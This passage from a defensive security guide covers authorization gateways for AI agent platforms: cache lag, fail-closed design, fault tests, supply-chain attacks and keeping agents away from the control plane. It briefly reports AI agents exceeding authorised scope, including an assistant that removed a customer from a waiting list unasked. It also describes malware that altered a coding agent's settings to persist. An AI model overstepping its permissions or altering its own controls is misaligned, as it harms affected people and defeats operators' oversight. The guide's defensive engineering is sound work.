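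For the example platform, where each gateway has a decision service on its own machine, the gateway cache probably isn't worth having. It saves a small fraction of a tool call's time, but it can add up to 60 seconds to the revocation lag and makes key collisions possible. Even if the cache currently supplies the decisions for 90% of calls, removing it would only increase the load on the decision services from 5 decisions a second to 50.

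Caching makes more sense in other designs. A central decision service adds a network trip to every call. Relationship engines may also have to follow long chains of nested groups, and Pang and colleagues call handling popular groups and documents the most critical problem in keeping Zanzibar fast. Zanzibar handles more than 10 million queries a second, so its need for caches is weak evidence that a platform handling 50 a second needs them. A cache can also keep some calls working while the decision service is down.

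A team that keeps a gateway cache can limit it to read-only calls and send every refund and outgoing email to the decision service. The team could also cache only refusals. An outdated refusal may block someone who has just gained access, but it never lets through a call that the current rules forbid. However, most calls on a healthy platform are permitted, so caching only refusals would save little time.

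Removing the gateway cache doesn't affect the caches inside the engine, where all five of the 2026 flaws were. A team should list the engine caches separately and turn off any it doesn't need for its traffic.

### Tests for collisions and for lag

The best test for collisions is to run two copies of the system with identical rules and data, one with every cache on and the other with every cache off, and send both the same long series of random calls. Every pair of answers should match. The rules and data must stay fixed during the test, since otherwise an outdated answer would look like a collision.

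Completely random calls rarely collide, so the program should include pairs that a bad key would confuse:

- two calls with a separator or a control character on different sides of a field boundary
- an empty argument and a missing one
- a nested list and a flat list with the same items
- the number 1 and the text "1"
- the same user name and order number under two tenants
- two calls that differ only in the value of a condition

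Each pair should contain one call that the rules permit and one that they forbid, and the program should send them in both orders. If it always sends the forbidden call first, the cache stores a refusal, and the test won't show whether the cache can reuse a stored permit for the forbidden call.

The SpiceDB timing flaw appeared only intermittently, so the program should also send many calls at once, including requests that list a user's documents. A clean run doesn't rule out a rare fault. If n independent trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that limit is about one failure in 1,000.

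The tests for lag use a dummy account whose agent makes two calls a second. The expected results below apply to the example platform when its cache key includes the policy version.

| Test | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn permission | Remove the account from the refunds group while its agent repeats the same call through all 30 gateways. | The last call succeeds no more than 20 seconds after publication. |
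| Long-lived entry | Repeat a permitted call for five minutes without changing the policy. | The decision service gets a new query at least every 60 seconds. |
| Expired token | Make a call one second before the token expires, then repeat it. | Every call fails once the token has expired. |
| New document | Remove the account from a folder, save a new document there at once, and have the agent request it. | The agent never gets the document, if the platform records version numbers with documents. |

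The first test uses all 30 gateways because testing only one would probably understate the lag. If a gateway's decision service polls every 20 seconds and the removal happens at a random moment, the average wait is 10 seconds. With 30 services polling independently, the longest wait averages 20 × 30/31, or about 19.4 seconds, so one run comes close to the worst case. The tester should also record when the removal was requested, because the lag includes the time from request to publication.

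## What happens when no decision can be obtained

A gateway will sometimes be unable to get a decision it needs. If it then lets calls through, an attacker can get past the policy by making the decision service too slow to answer, without having to forge a bundle or add Dana to the refunds group. Slowing the service may require no special access.

The Envoy proxy had a flaw of this kind. Its `failure_mode_allow` setting determines whether a request goes through when a query to an external authorization service fails. GitHub's *GHSA-gq3v-vvhj-96j6* explains that clients using the PROXY protocol, which passes on a client's original address, could make Envoy send an invalid query. If the setting was `true`, the request then went through, even though the authorization service was running normally. Vulners' *CVE-2024-23324* lists versions 1.26.7, 1.27.3, 1.28.1 and 1.29.1 as the fixes and says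 there is no known workaround. But the GitHub advisory describes the bypass as happening when the setting is `true`, so changing it to `false` should have prevented the bypass.

### Timeouts and errors

A gateway must eventually stop waiting for a decision. Older documentation for Envoy's *External Authorization* gives a default limit of 200 milliseconds, so an attacker only needs to delay answers by that long to cause a timeout. A longer limit tolerates more delay, but waiting calls tie up the gateway's connections for longer.

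Under Microsoft's *ADR 0013*, a design decision dated 10 April 2026, the Agent Governance Toolkit denies a call whenever evaluation fails, whether because of malformed input, a timeout or a faulty search pattern. No setting turns this off. Microsoft accepts that a configuration mistake will block legitimate calls until someone fixes it, because people notice blocked calls quickly and may never notice calls that wrongly succeed.

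Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (16 May 2026) is less consistent. If none of its own rules match, the toolkit can consult an outside engine such as OPA. One clause requires a denial if communication with that engine fails. Under another, the toolkit skips any engine that returns an error and, if they all do, applies the default action, which is "allow" unless changed.

The two clauses are compatible if the first covers crashes and the second covers errors that the engine's adapter reports normally. But under that reading, an adapter that catches an OPA timeout and reports it would turn a refusal into a permit. Setting the default action to "deny" prevents this under either reading.

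### Answers without a verdict

Narkar's 2019 assessment of OPA recommends that applications refuse a call if OPA returns any status other than 200, and the *Fail-closed behavior guide* of a small open-source agent gateway applies the same rule. This is still good advice, but it doesn't cover a 200 response that contains no decision. If a gateway asks OPA's Data API for a rule that has no value, OPA returns status 200 and a body with no `result` field. This can happen because someone misspelt the rule's name, because OPA has no policy yet, or because the rule's conditions failed and its author gave it no default. A gateway that blocks calls only on an explicit `false` will let the call through in all three cases, so it is safer to forward calls only on an explicit `true`.

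Microsoft's engine can also permit a call because a fact is missing. Its specification treats any condition on a missing field as false, so a rule that denies refunds of $500 or more doesn't match a refund with no amount. Cedar's forbid rules have a similar weakness, but Cedar still needs another rule to permit the call, whereas the default action in Microsoft's engine permits it.

### A service that starts before its policy

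OPA starts empty, so an attacker who can crash a decision service can repeatedly return it to that state if the service doesn't save its bundle to disk.

A decision service that has loaded only some of its policy and data is more dangerous than one that has loaded none. Open Policy Agent (OPA) doesn't guarantee the order in which it loads multiple bundles. Suppose the refund rule permits members of the refunds group who aren't on the list of suspended accounts, and that list comes in a separate bundle. Until that bundle loads, OPA treats no account as suspended, so a suspended member can issue refunds. OPA returns status 200 and `true`, so the gateway can't tell from the response that the list is missing.

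Microsoft's threat model for its toolkit lists four configurations in which agents can run without effective rules. Microsoft credits them to the security company Periculo:

| Configuration | Why calls pass | Microsoft's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No policies loaded | The default action is "allow" | Always load policy files, and use strict mode in production |
| Permissive mode in production | This mode allows every action by default | Keep it for development and testing |
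| A tool registered under an unexpected name | Rules that use the expected name don't match | Use strict mode, which blocks unknown tools, and match name patterns |
| Governance module imported but not configured | The agent appears governed, but no rules apply | Check the real state with the commands `agt doctor` and `agt audit` |

Strict mode is the stronger remedy for renamed tools. A pattern that looks for "refund" won't match a tool called "issue_credit".

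Newer versions have only partly changed this. The May draft still requires the engine to allow everything when it has no policy. Version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's command-line package came out two weeks later, on 30 May (PyPI, 2026).

Version 5.0 replaces the policy layer, and Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* states that the new layer will deny calls after any runtime error. An early test release, Agent Governance Toolkit's *agt-policies*, also reports a failure if rules exist but aren't attached to any checkpoint, so a team won't wrongly assume that those rules are being enforced. However, it still treats an empty list of allowed tools as no restriction, for compatibility with older policies. A team should test the new layer with no rules at all, since having no rules may not count as an error.

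GitLab's agent platform also treats errors and missing rules differently. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a persistent error in the governance service leaves the agent with no tools, but a tool with no rule defaults to "Always Allow". An attacker would therefore gain more by deleting a rule than by crashing the service.

Defaults can differ even between versions of the same toolkit. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an integration for Strands, a framework for building agents, that refuses any call matching no rule. Its error setting defaults to `throw` but can be changed to `proceed`, which Microsoft's own design rules out.

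A spelling mistake can have the same effect as a missing policy. Netresearch's *ADR-113* (2026) describes a check on language-model tools in an extension for TYPO3, a content management system. The check blocked tools only if its setting was exactly `enforce`. With `ENFORCE`, `enforced` or an empty value, it recorded what it would have blocked but let the tools run. Netresearch changed the check so that every value except `observe` now enforces the rules.

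### Overload by costly requests or a huge bundle

An attacker can overload a decision service with very few calls if each takes a lot of work to evaluate. For example, a rule that checks a list for duplicates might compare every item with every other. A list of 10 items needs about 100 comparisons, and a list of 10,000 needs about 100 million. Microsoft warns that some search patterns can similarly take extremely long to run on certain texts.

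Suppose a decision service has one processor and a hijacked agent sends two calls a second, each of which takes 0.6 seconds to evaluate. The service receives 1.2 seconds of work every second, so a queue builds up and other agents' calls time out too. If the service stops evaluating each query when the gateway times out after 200 milliseconds, the attack uses only 0.4 seconds of processor time every second, and most other calls get an answer.

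Limiting the number of calls per agent won't prevent this attack, because two calls a second is normal for a busy agent. The gateway should also limit the size of arguments and the length of lists, and the decision service should limit evaluation time.

Limits should apply to each agent and each tenant separately. By default, Microsoft's specification rejects new requests once 10 are running, and it suggests slowing them down once 8 are running. If all the agents behind a gateway shared that limit, one agent with 10 slow calls could block the others.

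An oversized bundle could do more damage because all 30 decision services would download it within 20 seconds. Each could run out of memory, restart, download the bundle again and crash again. A signature doesn't prevent this, since OPA must read the bundle before checking the files' hashes. OPA limits the size of bundles it downloads, according to Narkar. The team should set that limit well below the machine's memory and also test how OPA handles a small compressed file that expands to a huge one.

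### What gateways and Kubernetes do by default

Envoy sets `failure_mode_allow` to `false` by default, so it refuses requests if the authorization service is unavailable. The source for this default is an older version of the documentation, but a sample configuration in a newer version also uses `false`. Higress' *External Authentication* gives the same default for that gateway's plugin, which follows Envoy's design.

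Kubernetes can consult outside services, called admission webhooks, before it accepts a change to a cluster. If a webhook fails, Kubernetes rejects the change by default, according to Notist's slides *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*. Products that install webhooks can override this default. Version 2.13 of KEDA, a tool that scales applications automatically, sets its webhooks so that a failure lets the change through, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*.

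A webhook that fails closed can still be bypassed. Notist's *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* describes a Kyverno installation that rejected changes on failure but removed its own webhook when the last Kyverno replica shut down cleanly. Kubernetes would then have had no webhook to call, so an attacker with permission to scale Kyverno to zero replicas could have turned off the check. Gateways on the example platform should have a fixed list of required checks and treat a missing decision service as a failure.

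### The case for failing open

Blocking every call also does harm. Customers can't get refunds or find out where their orders are, and staff may have no other way to do the work. If a control causes a long outage, operators under pressure may switch it off and leave it off.

Failing closed can also prevent recovery. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes a Kubernetes cluster in which a webhook can't run until someone adds a machine, and nobody can add a machine until the webhook approves it. Administrators can break the deadlock by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't send that change to webhooks. But a program that automatically restores the configuration may undo the repair.

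For these reasons, Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends that webhooks covering every resource type fail open, with monitoring to find anything that got through. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training course, argues that most policy checks should fail open, because missing a check during a rare outage does less harm than blocking every change.

These arguments are convincing for many changes to a cluster, where an administrator can find a bad resource and delete it. They are much weaker for an agent that sends money or emails, since finding a bad refund afterwards doesn't return the money. They also treat outages as rare accidents, but an attacker can cause an outage and have calls ready to send during it.

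### Decide by class of action

A team can set different rules for different kinds of calls. Suppose all the decision services on the example platform fail for five minutes, and agents make 15,000 calls in that time, 1,500 of which move money or change data.

| Rule during the outage | Calls that run without a decision | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 15,000, of which 1,500 change money or data | None |
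| Fail closed | None | 15,000 |
| Refuse only calls that change money or data | 13,500 | 1,500 |

The last option is the best of the three for this platform, and its advantage is larger if someone caused the outage deliberately. The 1,500 calls are ordinary traffic, but an attacker would use the outage to make refunds. If the platform failed open, one busy agent could make 600 refunds of $499 in five minutes, a total of $299,400.

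Among the 13,500 other calls, looking up opening hours is safe, but a hijacked agent could use order lookups to copy customers' addresses. The gateway could limit each agent to 10 order lookups a minute during an outage, so a busy agent could make 50 in five minutes instead of 600.

The gateway can hold refused refunds and request a decision when the service recovers, so they don't have to be lost. Access tokens last only 300 seconds, so refunds from the start of the outage will need new tokens. The gateway should also release the held calls gradually, because 1,500 calls equal 30 seconds of the platform's entire normal traffic.

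The gateway needs its own list of which tools belong to which class, since it can't query the decision service. This list is part of the engine configuration and needs the same protection. The gateway should put any tool that isn't on the list in the strictest class. It should never take the class from the tool's own description, which may come from an outside tool server.

### Keep a usable policy on every machine

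The best way to handle an outage is to prevent it from interrupting decisions. A decision service on each gateway's machine can keep making decisions with its last good policy when the bundle server or a network link fails.

That policy still needs a maximum age to defend against withheld updates. The limit can vary by type of action, such as 10 minutes for refunds and a day for opening hours, so that a failure in the signing process stops only some calls.

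Local copies do not protect against a fault that reaches all of them, such as a huge bundle or a rule that takes seconds to evaluate. To contain such faults, the team can release each bundle to one decision service and watch that service for two minutes before releasing the bundle to the other 29. This adds two minutes to the revocation lag, so urgent revocations should skip the wait.

A readiness check should keep traffic away from a gateway until its decision service has loaded all its bundles. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* describes a Health API for checking a running service and strongly recommends including bundle status in that check. The team can add two sample queries: a refund that the rules should permit, and a refund by a suspended account that they should refuse. Readiness should depend on having a complete, unexpired policy, not on reaching the bundle server. Otherwise,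 a bundle server failure would take all 30 gateways out of service while their rules were still good.

### Emergency access that expires

Some refunds can't wait for a long outage to end. If administrators respond by making every gateway fail open for 30 minutes, 90,000 calls run unchecked, including 9,000 that move money or change data. Someone also has to remember to restore the setting.

A safer design gives a named person a signed emergency pass:

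- Two people must approve the pass, which covers one type of call up to a fixed amount.
- Each gateway checks the signature itself, using a key that is separate from the bundle-signing key.
- The pass expires after 30 minutes, and extending it requires a new approval.
- Every use triggers an alert and creates a record outside the failed service.

Agents should not be able to use the pass. A person who issues one refund a minute can issue 30 before the pass expires, whereas a busy agent could issue 3,600. The limits matter because an attacker might cause an outage to get emergency access turned on.

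The tools for repairing the decision service also need a route that doesn't pass through the gateways. If a maintenance agent has to get permission from the failed service before restarting it, the platform has the same deadlock as the Kubernetes cluster.

### A stop command that works without the decision service

Operators also need a way to halt agents immediately. They could publish a policy bundle that denies every call, but up to 4,000 calls could still succeed during the 80-second revocation lag. If an attacker has frozen updates, the bundle won't arrive.

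The stop command should go directly to each gateway over a separate connection, and the gateway should check for it before looking in the cache or asking for a decision. It should save the command to disk, so that restarting the gateway doesn't cancel the stop.

A compromised gateway could ignore the command, so operators should also be able to disable the gateways' credentials at the payment system and other important tools. This also stops calls that the gateway has forwarded but the tool has not yet carried out. A signed permit would otherwise remain usable for about five seconds.

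Microsoft's toolkit includes a kill switch in the component that runs agents. A team that relies on the switch should check that it still works when the agent's process hangs or comes under an attacker's control.

Anyone who can issue a stop command can cause an outage, so operators need to log in before issuing one, and the platform should record who did. One person should be able to stop the agents, because delay can increase the damage, but restarting them should require two people.

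### Fault-injection tests

A tester can run these tests on a staging copy of the platform. Except where noted in the table, each test uses a $20 refund that the rules normally permit, so a refusal shows that the gateway failed closed. The tester should also look up the opening hours during each test to confirm that harmless calls still work where they should.

| Fault | What to do | Expected result |
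|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Delay every answer from the decision service by one second. | The refund fails, and the opening hours are still available. |
| Error | Return status 500, then stop the service completely. | The refund fails both times. |
| No verdict | Ask for a rule that doesn't exist. | The refund fails despite status 200. |
| Missing policy | Start the service with no bundle, then without the list of suspended accounts. | The gateway receives no traffic until every bundle has loaded. |
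| Misspelt setting | Change the enforcement setting to a word that doesn't exist. | The platform refuses to start or enforces the rules. |
| Expired policy | Stop signing new timestamp files. | Refunds stop after 10 minutes at most, and the opening hours stay available. |
| Costly requests | Have one agent send very long lists twice a second. | The gateway rejects the lists, and other agents' refunds still succeed. |
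| Oversized bundle | Serve a bundle above the size limit, then a small one that expands beyond it. | The service rejects both and keeps working with its old rules. |
| Emergency access | Stop the decision service, use a pass, and use it again after it expires. | The first refund succeeds and raises an alert. The second fails. |
| Stop command | Shut down the decision services and the bundle server, issue the command, and restart a gateway. | No call reaches a tool, before or after the restart. |

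## Administrator accounts, software dependencies and the agent's own access

The control plane depends on third-party software and on the people who administer its machines. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account or one of the software packages can get a bad refund approved without forging a bundle or causing an outage. An agent can do the same if it has access to the systems that restrain it.

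### From a stolen build token to a $50,000 refund limit

Suppose the example platform's build pipeline runs a security scanner on every change, and an attacker has tampered with the scanner's latest release. The scanner shares an environment with the steps that publish bundles, so it can read their access tokens. The attack takes four steps:

1. The scanner sends the attacker the token that the pipeline uses to fetch rules from the policy store. Whoever created the token also gave it write access.
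2. The attacker uses the token to raise the refund limit from $500 to $50,000 in the approved rules.
3. The pipeline builds a bundle and sends it to the signing service, which signs it.
4. The pipeline uploads the bundle, and all 30 decision services activate it within 20 seconds.

The attacker does not need the signing key or the engine configuration. The bundle has a genuine signature and a new version number, so it passes every delivery check.

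*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in July 2025. The attacker used an overly powerful token from the build configuration to add destructive instructions to the source code. The official release process then included them in version 1.84.0. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the instructions from running. It revoked the token and released version 1.85.0.

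On the example platform, the attack relies on permissions that the pipeline doesn't need:

| Permission the attack uses | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|
| The scanner can read release tokens | The scanner runs in a separate environment without tokens |
| The build token can write to the policy store | The build token can only read approved rules |
| The signing service signs whatever the pipeline sends | The signing service signs only bundles that match a second build |

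Machines with different administrators build the bundle a second time from the approved rules and the same snapshot of policy data. The signing service compares the hashes of the files in the two bundles. Without this comparison, anyone who controls the pipeline can have any bundle signed, which is nearly as useful as stealing the key.

### Permissions that one account should never combine

No single identity, whether a person's or a program's, should be able to write policy, sign it and alter the engine configuration. The example platform could divide these powers as follows:

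| Identity | Write rules | Get a bundle signed | Change engine configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy author | With a colleague's approval | No | No |
| Build pipeline | No | Only if it matches the second build | No |
| Platform administrator | No | No | With a colleague's approval |
| Agent | No | No | No |

Configuration changes need approval because anyone who controls the trusted key and the bundle address does not need the other two powers. An administrator who can install software on the gateways could replace a decision service with a program that permits everything, so software deployments also need a colleague's approval.

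A stolen cloud role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) can undo this separation. If the policy store, signing key and gateways are all in one cloud account, an attacker whose stolen role can edit permissions can give it access to all three. The attacker can then sign a bundle with the $50,000 limit and upload it.

Keeping the signing key in a separate cloud account with different administrators breaks that chain, because the stolen role has no permissions there. The attacker could still replace software on the gateways, so nobody should hold such a role permanently. An administrator could request it for 30 minutes with a colleague's approval.

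A tester can check the separation in staging by logging in as each identity and trying every action marked "No" in the table. The tester should also try to grant each identity the missing permissions. Every attempt should fail.

### Roles that the gateway doesn't enforce

Roles restrict access only if the software checks them. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to language models and stores the API keys for the model providers. The security company Check Point found a missing authorization check in LiteLLM, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*.

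This flaw, CVE-2026-35029, let even read-only users reach administrative functions. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that these users could replace an administrator's credentials with their own, or make the gateway download and run code. A second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, let any user redirect the gateway's requests to an attacker's server and capture the API keys. Version 1.83.9 fixes both flaws.

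Check Point recommends testing whether limited accounts can exceed their permissions. A tester should log in with the least-privileged account and call every administrative function directly, including those that the web interface hides from that account.

The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports a critical flaw in Bifrost, another AI gateway, that let attackers run commands if the operator had turned off authentication for the management interface. Release transports/v2.1.0 fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-90898. Management interfaces should require a login even on an internal network, since an agent's tools may be able to reach that network.

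### Tenant administrators and shared rules

Suppose 25 online shops share the example platform. Each shop's administrator can edit that shop's rules, while the operator maintains the shared rules. A shop administrator who could change a shared rule would affect agents at the other 24 shops.

This could happen, for example, if the editing function checked that the caller is an administrator but not which shop they administer. A bookshop's administrator could then submit the identifier of a shared rule and edit it.

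Names can cause the same problem. For example, a shared rule might let the group "platform-support" read any shop's orders. If shops can create groups and all group names go into one list, the bookshop's administrator can add an account to "platform-support" and read a pharmacy's orders.

To keep refunds under $500 in Cedar, the operator has to write a shared rule that forbids refunds of $500 or more. A shared rule that permits refunds under $500 doesn't set a limit, because a shop can add another rule that permits refunds under $50,000. The gateway also has to reject refunds with no amount.

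Two measures prevent most of these attacks:

- The platform takes the shop's identity from the administrator's login and adds it to the name of everything the shop creates. The bookshop's group becomes "bookshop/platform-support", which the shared rule doesn't mention.
- Shared rules have their own store, and the service that edits shops' rules has no write access to it. If a developer forgets a check in that service, the shared rules are still safe.

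The operator's support staff also need limits, because an account that can act for all 25 shops is worth stealing. Staff can request access to one shop at a time, with a set expiry.

To test the separation, a tester can create two shops and call every administrative function from the first, using identifiers that belong to the second or to shared rules. Nothing outside the first shop should change.

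### How attackers got into LiteLLM's releases

Gateways and governance libraries have access to every tool call and often hold credentials, so an attacker who controls their code may not need an account. LiteLLM was compromised this way in March 2026.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. According to Akamai (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's code repository to steal an access token, and used it about three weeks later. The LiteLLM developers believe their pipeline then ran a compromised version of Trivy because it didn't specify which version to use (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). They also believe the scanner could read long-lived credentials for publishing releases, because all the pipeline's steps shared an environment.

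The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The times for 24 March below combine Dholakia and Jaff's account with the intervals in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers steal the token from Trivy's repository |
| 19 March | Reports emerge that they have used it |
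| 24 March, 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI, and 1.82.8 follows soon after |
| 24 March, about 11:58 | PyPI receives the first of 13 reports |
| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 24 March, by 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted both versions |
| 30 March | LiteLLM releases a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline |

Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The longer figure is more plausible because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and at its estimate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000. The safest window to use is the one in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

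The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to the attackers. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers can install it automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on an affected machine or build job as exposed. On the example platform, that would include the gateways' credentials for the payment system and any build job's access to the signing service. Removing the package would not be enough, because the attackers would still have the credentials.

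People outside the project raised the alarm. One of them, Callum McMahon, reported the malware to PyPI and, according to Willison (2026), used the language model Claude to help confirm it. A review of LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would have missed the malware because, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, only the published package contained it.

### What pinning, signatures and provenance would have stopped

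Pinning a dependency means specifying its exact version, preferably with a hash of the file. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pin and took the latest version. Pinning the Trivy scanner would probably also have kept the compromised version out of LiteLLM's pipeline.

A cooldown, trusted publishing and build provenance would also have helped. A cooldown makes the installer ignore very new releases. Trusted publishing replaces stored upload tokens with short-lived ones that PyPI issues to an approved build system. Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package.

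| Measure | Effect on the malicious LiteLLM versions | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Users pinned to 1.82.6 would not have installed them | A flaw in the pinned version |
| Three-day cooldown | Installers would have ignored them until after the quarantine | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
| Trusted publishing | The pipeline would have held no long-lived PyPI token to steal | An attacker who controls the official release process |
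| Signed releases | Users who checked would have found no valid signature | A thief who also has the signing key |
| Build provenance | Users who checked would have found no record of an official build | Malicious code in the official source |

The signing key needs to be kept in a separate environment from the release credentials. If LiteLLM had stored a signing key with its release credentials, the scanner could have read the key too. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing and now signs its container images.

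Build provenance would not have stopped the Amazon Q attack, because the malicious instructions were in the official source and went through the official build. A build token without write access would have stopped it, as would a mandatory review of changes.

A valid signature also doesn't protect someone who installs the wrong package. Microsoft warns that an attacker could publish "agent-os-kernal", a misspelling of one of its toolkit's packages. The attacker could sign that package with their own key, so the installer has to check that the signature comes from the expected publisher.

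A team can test these measures with a private package registry. The team publishes a harmless new version of a gateway dependency, then replaces the pinned file with a different one under the same version number. A build should ignore the new version and reject the replaced file. The team should also try a correctly signed package from an unknown publisher, which the build should refuse.

### When the pinned version has a flaw

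After the attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. This protected them from the malware, but both 1.82.6 and the clean 1.83.0 release had a separate serious flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) lists versions from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 as vulnerable.

When LiteLLM checked a caller's API key, it inserted the key into the text of a database query, so someone without an account could send a false key that changed the query. OSV rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) says the flaw gave attackers access to the gateway's database, and cites the security company Sysdig, which reported exploitation attempts about 36 hours after disclosure. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May with a deadline of 11 May, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208*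 (2026).

A cooldown can make this problem worse. A three-day cooldown would delay a fix released on the day of disclosure, and attacks could begin halfway through the wait. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with vulnerability scanning. It notes that the dependency updaters Dependabot and Renovate skip cooldowns for security fixes by default.

A person should confirm that a security fix is real before the platform skips the cooldown, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as urgent.

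### An agent that can change its own limits

In tests during 2026, agents from AI laboratories exceeded their authorised scope.

Agents can also take unapproved actions in ordinary use. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed news reports of an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved these changes, and the assistant couldn't reverse the removal. A threat model should therefore cover everything an agent's access makes possible, whether or not an attacker is involved.

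A coding or operations agent may be able to reach the control plane through its normal work. It might edit the policy repository, as in the earlier example of a small company that keeps its access rules beside its code. It might also deploy a new version of the gateway or change its own settings file, which can determine which commands need approval.

Malware has already used such settings files. In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the malware added a command to a coding agent's settings so that the malware ran again whenever a session started. The malware used ordinary code to make this change, but an agent with write access to the file could do the same.

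The paper recommends making policy and configuration immutable to the agent, keeping policy in a separately authenticated control plane, and verifying it at the start of each session. The example platform could do this with a launcher, a small program that runs under an account the agent can't use:

1. Before the agent starts, the launcher fetches its approved settings from the control plane, using a credential that the agent doesn't have.
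2. The launcher verifies the signature on those settings with a key stored outside the agent's workspace.
3. It compares the local settings and startup instructions with the approved ones. If they differ, it raises an alert and doesn't start the agent.
4. It gives the agent read-only access to these files.

The order matters because a malicious startup command could run before a check inside the agent's own program. Read-only access prevents changes later in the session. Even so, local settings should never be the only control on an important action. For example, a refund should still need a permit from the decision service.

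A tester can add a harmless startup command to an agent's settings file and confirm that the launcher refuses to start the agent. The tester can then start a clean session and ask the agent to edit the same file, and the edit should fail.

### Search for paths to the control plane

Checking each permission separately can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose a coding agent on the example platform can change the gateway's source code. Any change to that code starts a deployment job whose token can alter the gateways' engine configuration. The agent has no permission to change the configuration, but it can add code that makes the deployment job do so.

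A reachability check looks for such chains. The team lists every agent's credentials and network routes, then draws an arrow from one identity to another whenever the first can control the second. The arrows should cover four kinds of access:

- reading another identity's password or token
- changing code or settings that another program will run
- connecting to a service that doesn't require a login
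- asking a more powerful agent to do something

The last kind includes people who can instruct an agent that has more access than they do. A customer may be able to start a chain this way.

For an agent *a*, let R(*a*) be the set containing the agent and every identity it can reach by following the arrows. Let W be the set of identities that can change rules, policy data, keys, engine configuration, cached decisions or existing log entries. The agent passes if the two sets have no member in common:

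R(*a*) ∩ W = ∅

In the coding example, the deployment job is in both sets, so the agent fails. The team can fix this by requiring a person to approve the code before the job receives its token. The agent can still propose changes, but it can no longer control what the job deploys.

Some paths are only one step long. Suppose a support agent's tool for updating customers' addresses can write to any field in the customer record. If the shop forbids refunds to customers with a fraud flag, that flag is policy data. A hijacked agent could clear it and then issue the refund. Limiting the tool to the address fields removes this path.

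The search can run automatically whenever someone grants a permission or adds a tool, but it will miss access that nobody recorded, such as a password in an old script. The team should also search each agent's workspace for credentials and test that every connection from there to the policy store, signing service, bundle server and management interfaces fails.

To test the search, the team can give a staging agent a token for a deployment job and run the search again. The search should report the new path.

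### What the national cyber agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that issues refunds without a person's approval may already exceed that limit.

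The table applies the agencies' main requests on privilege and isolation to the example platform.

| What the agencies ask for | On the example platform | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum privileges for each task, with just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions | The payment system accepts a credential for one refund only | Use the credential for a second refund. It fails. |
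| Agents can't modify their own privileges | Agents can't write to the policy store or the identity system | Have an agent add itself to the refunds group. It fails. |
| Approval, an expiry time and a record for delegation | A planning agent's grant to another agent ends with the task | Reuse the grant after the task. It fails. |
| A separate identity for every agent, and a registry of trusted agents | Gateways refuse agents that aren't in the registry | Remove a test agent from the registry and make a call. It fails. |
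| Separate domains for high-risk agents | Refund agents and coding agents run on separate networks | Connect from one network to the other. The connection fails. |
| No write access to logs | Agents' accounts can't change the log store | Try to alter an entry from an agent's account. It fails. |

The agencies also want a centralised policy decision point to check every request while the agent is running. They don't say whether one central service must answer every query or whether local services can apply centrally managed rules. Either arrangement can check every request, but a gateway that reuses cached permits skips some checks. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker exploits cached decisions to reach account functions that should need a new check each time.

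They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. But agents that use the same model and read the same text may all accept the same false claim, so their approvals aren't independent. On the example platform, only a person should count as the second approver for a change to policy or engine configuration.

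## Audit logs, detection and recovery

Suppose the $50,000 refund limit gets past every check and stays in force for two hours. At 50 calls a second, the platform makes 360,000 decisions in that time. The team has to notice the change, stop it and work out which refunds should not have gone through. Identifying those refunds depends on records the platform made before anyone noticed the change.

### What a decision record needs

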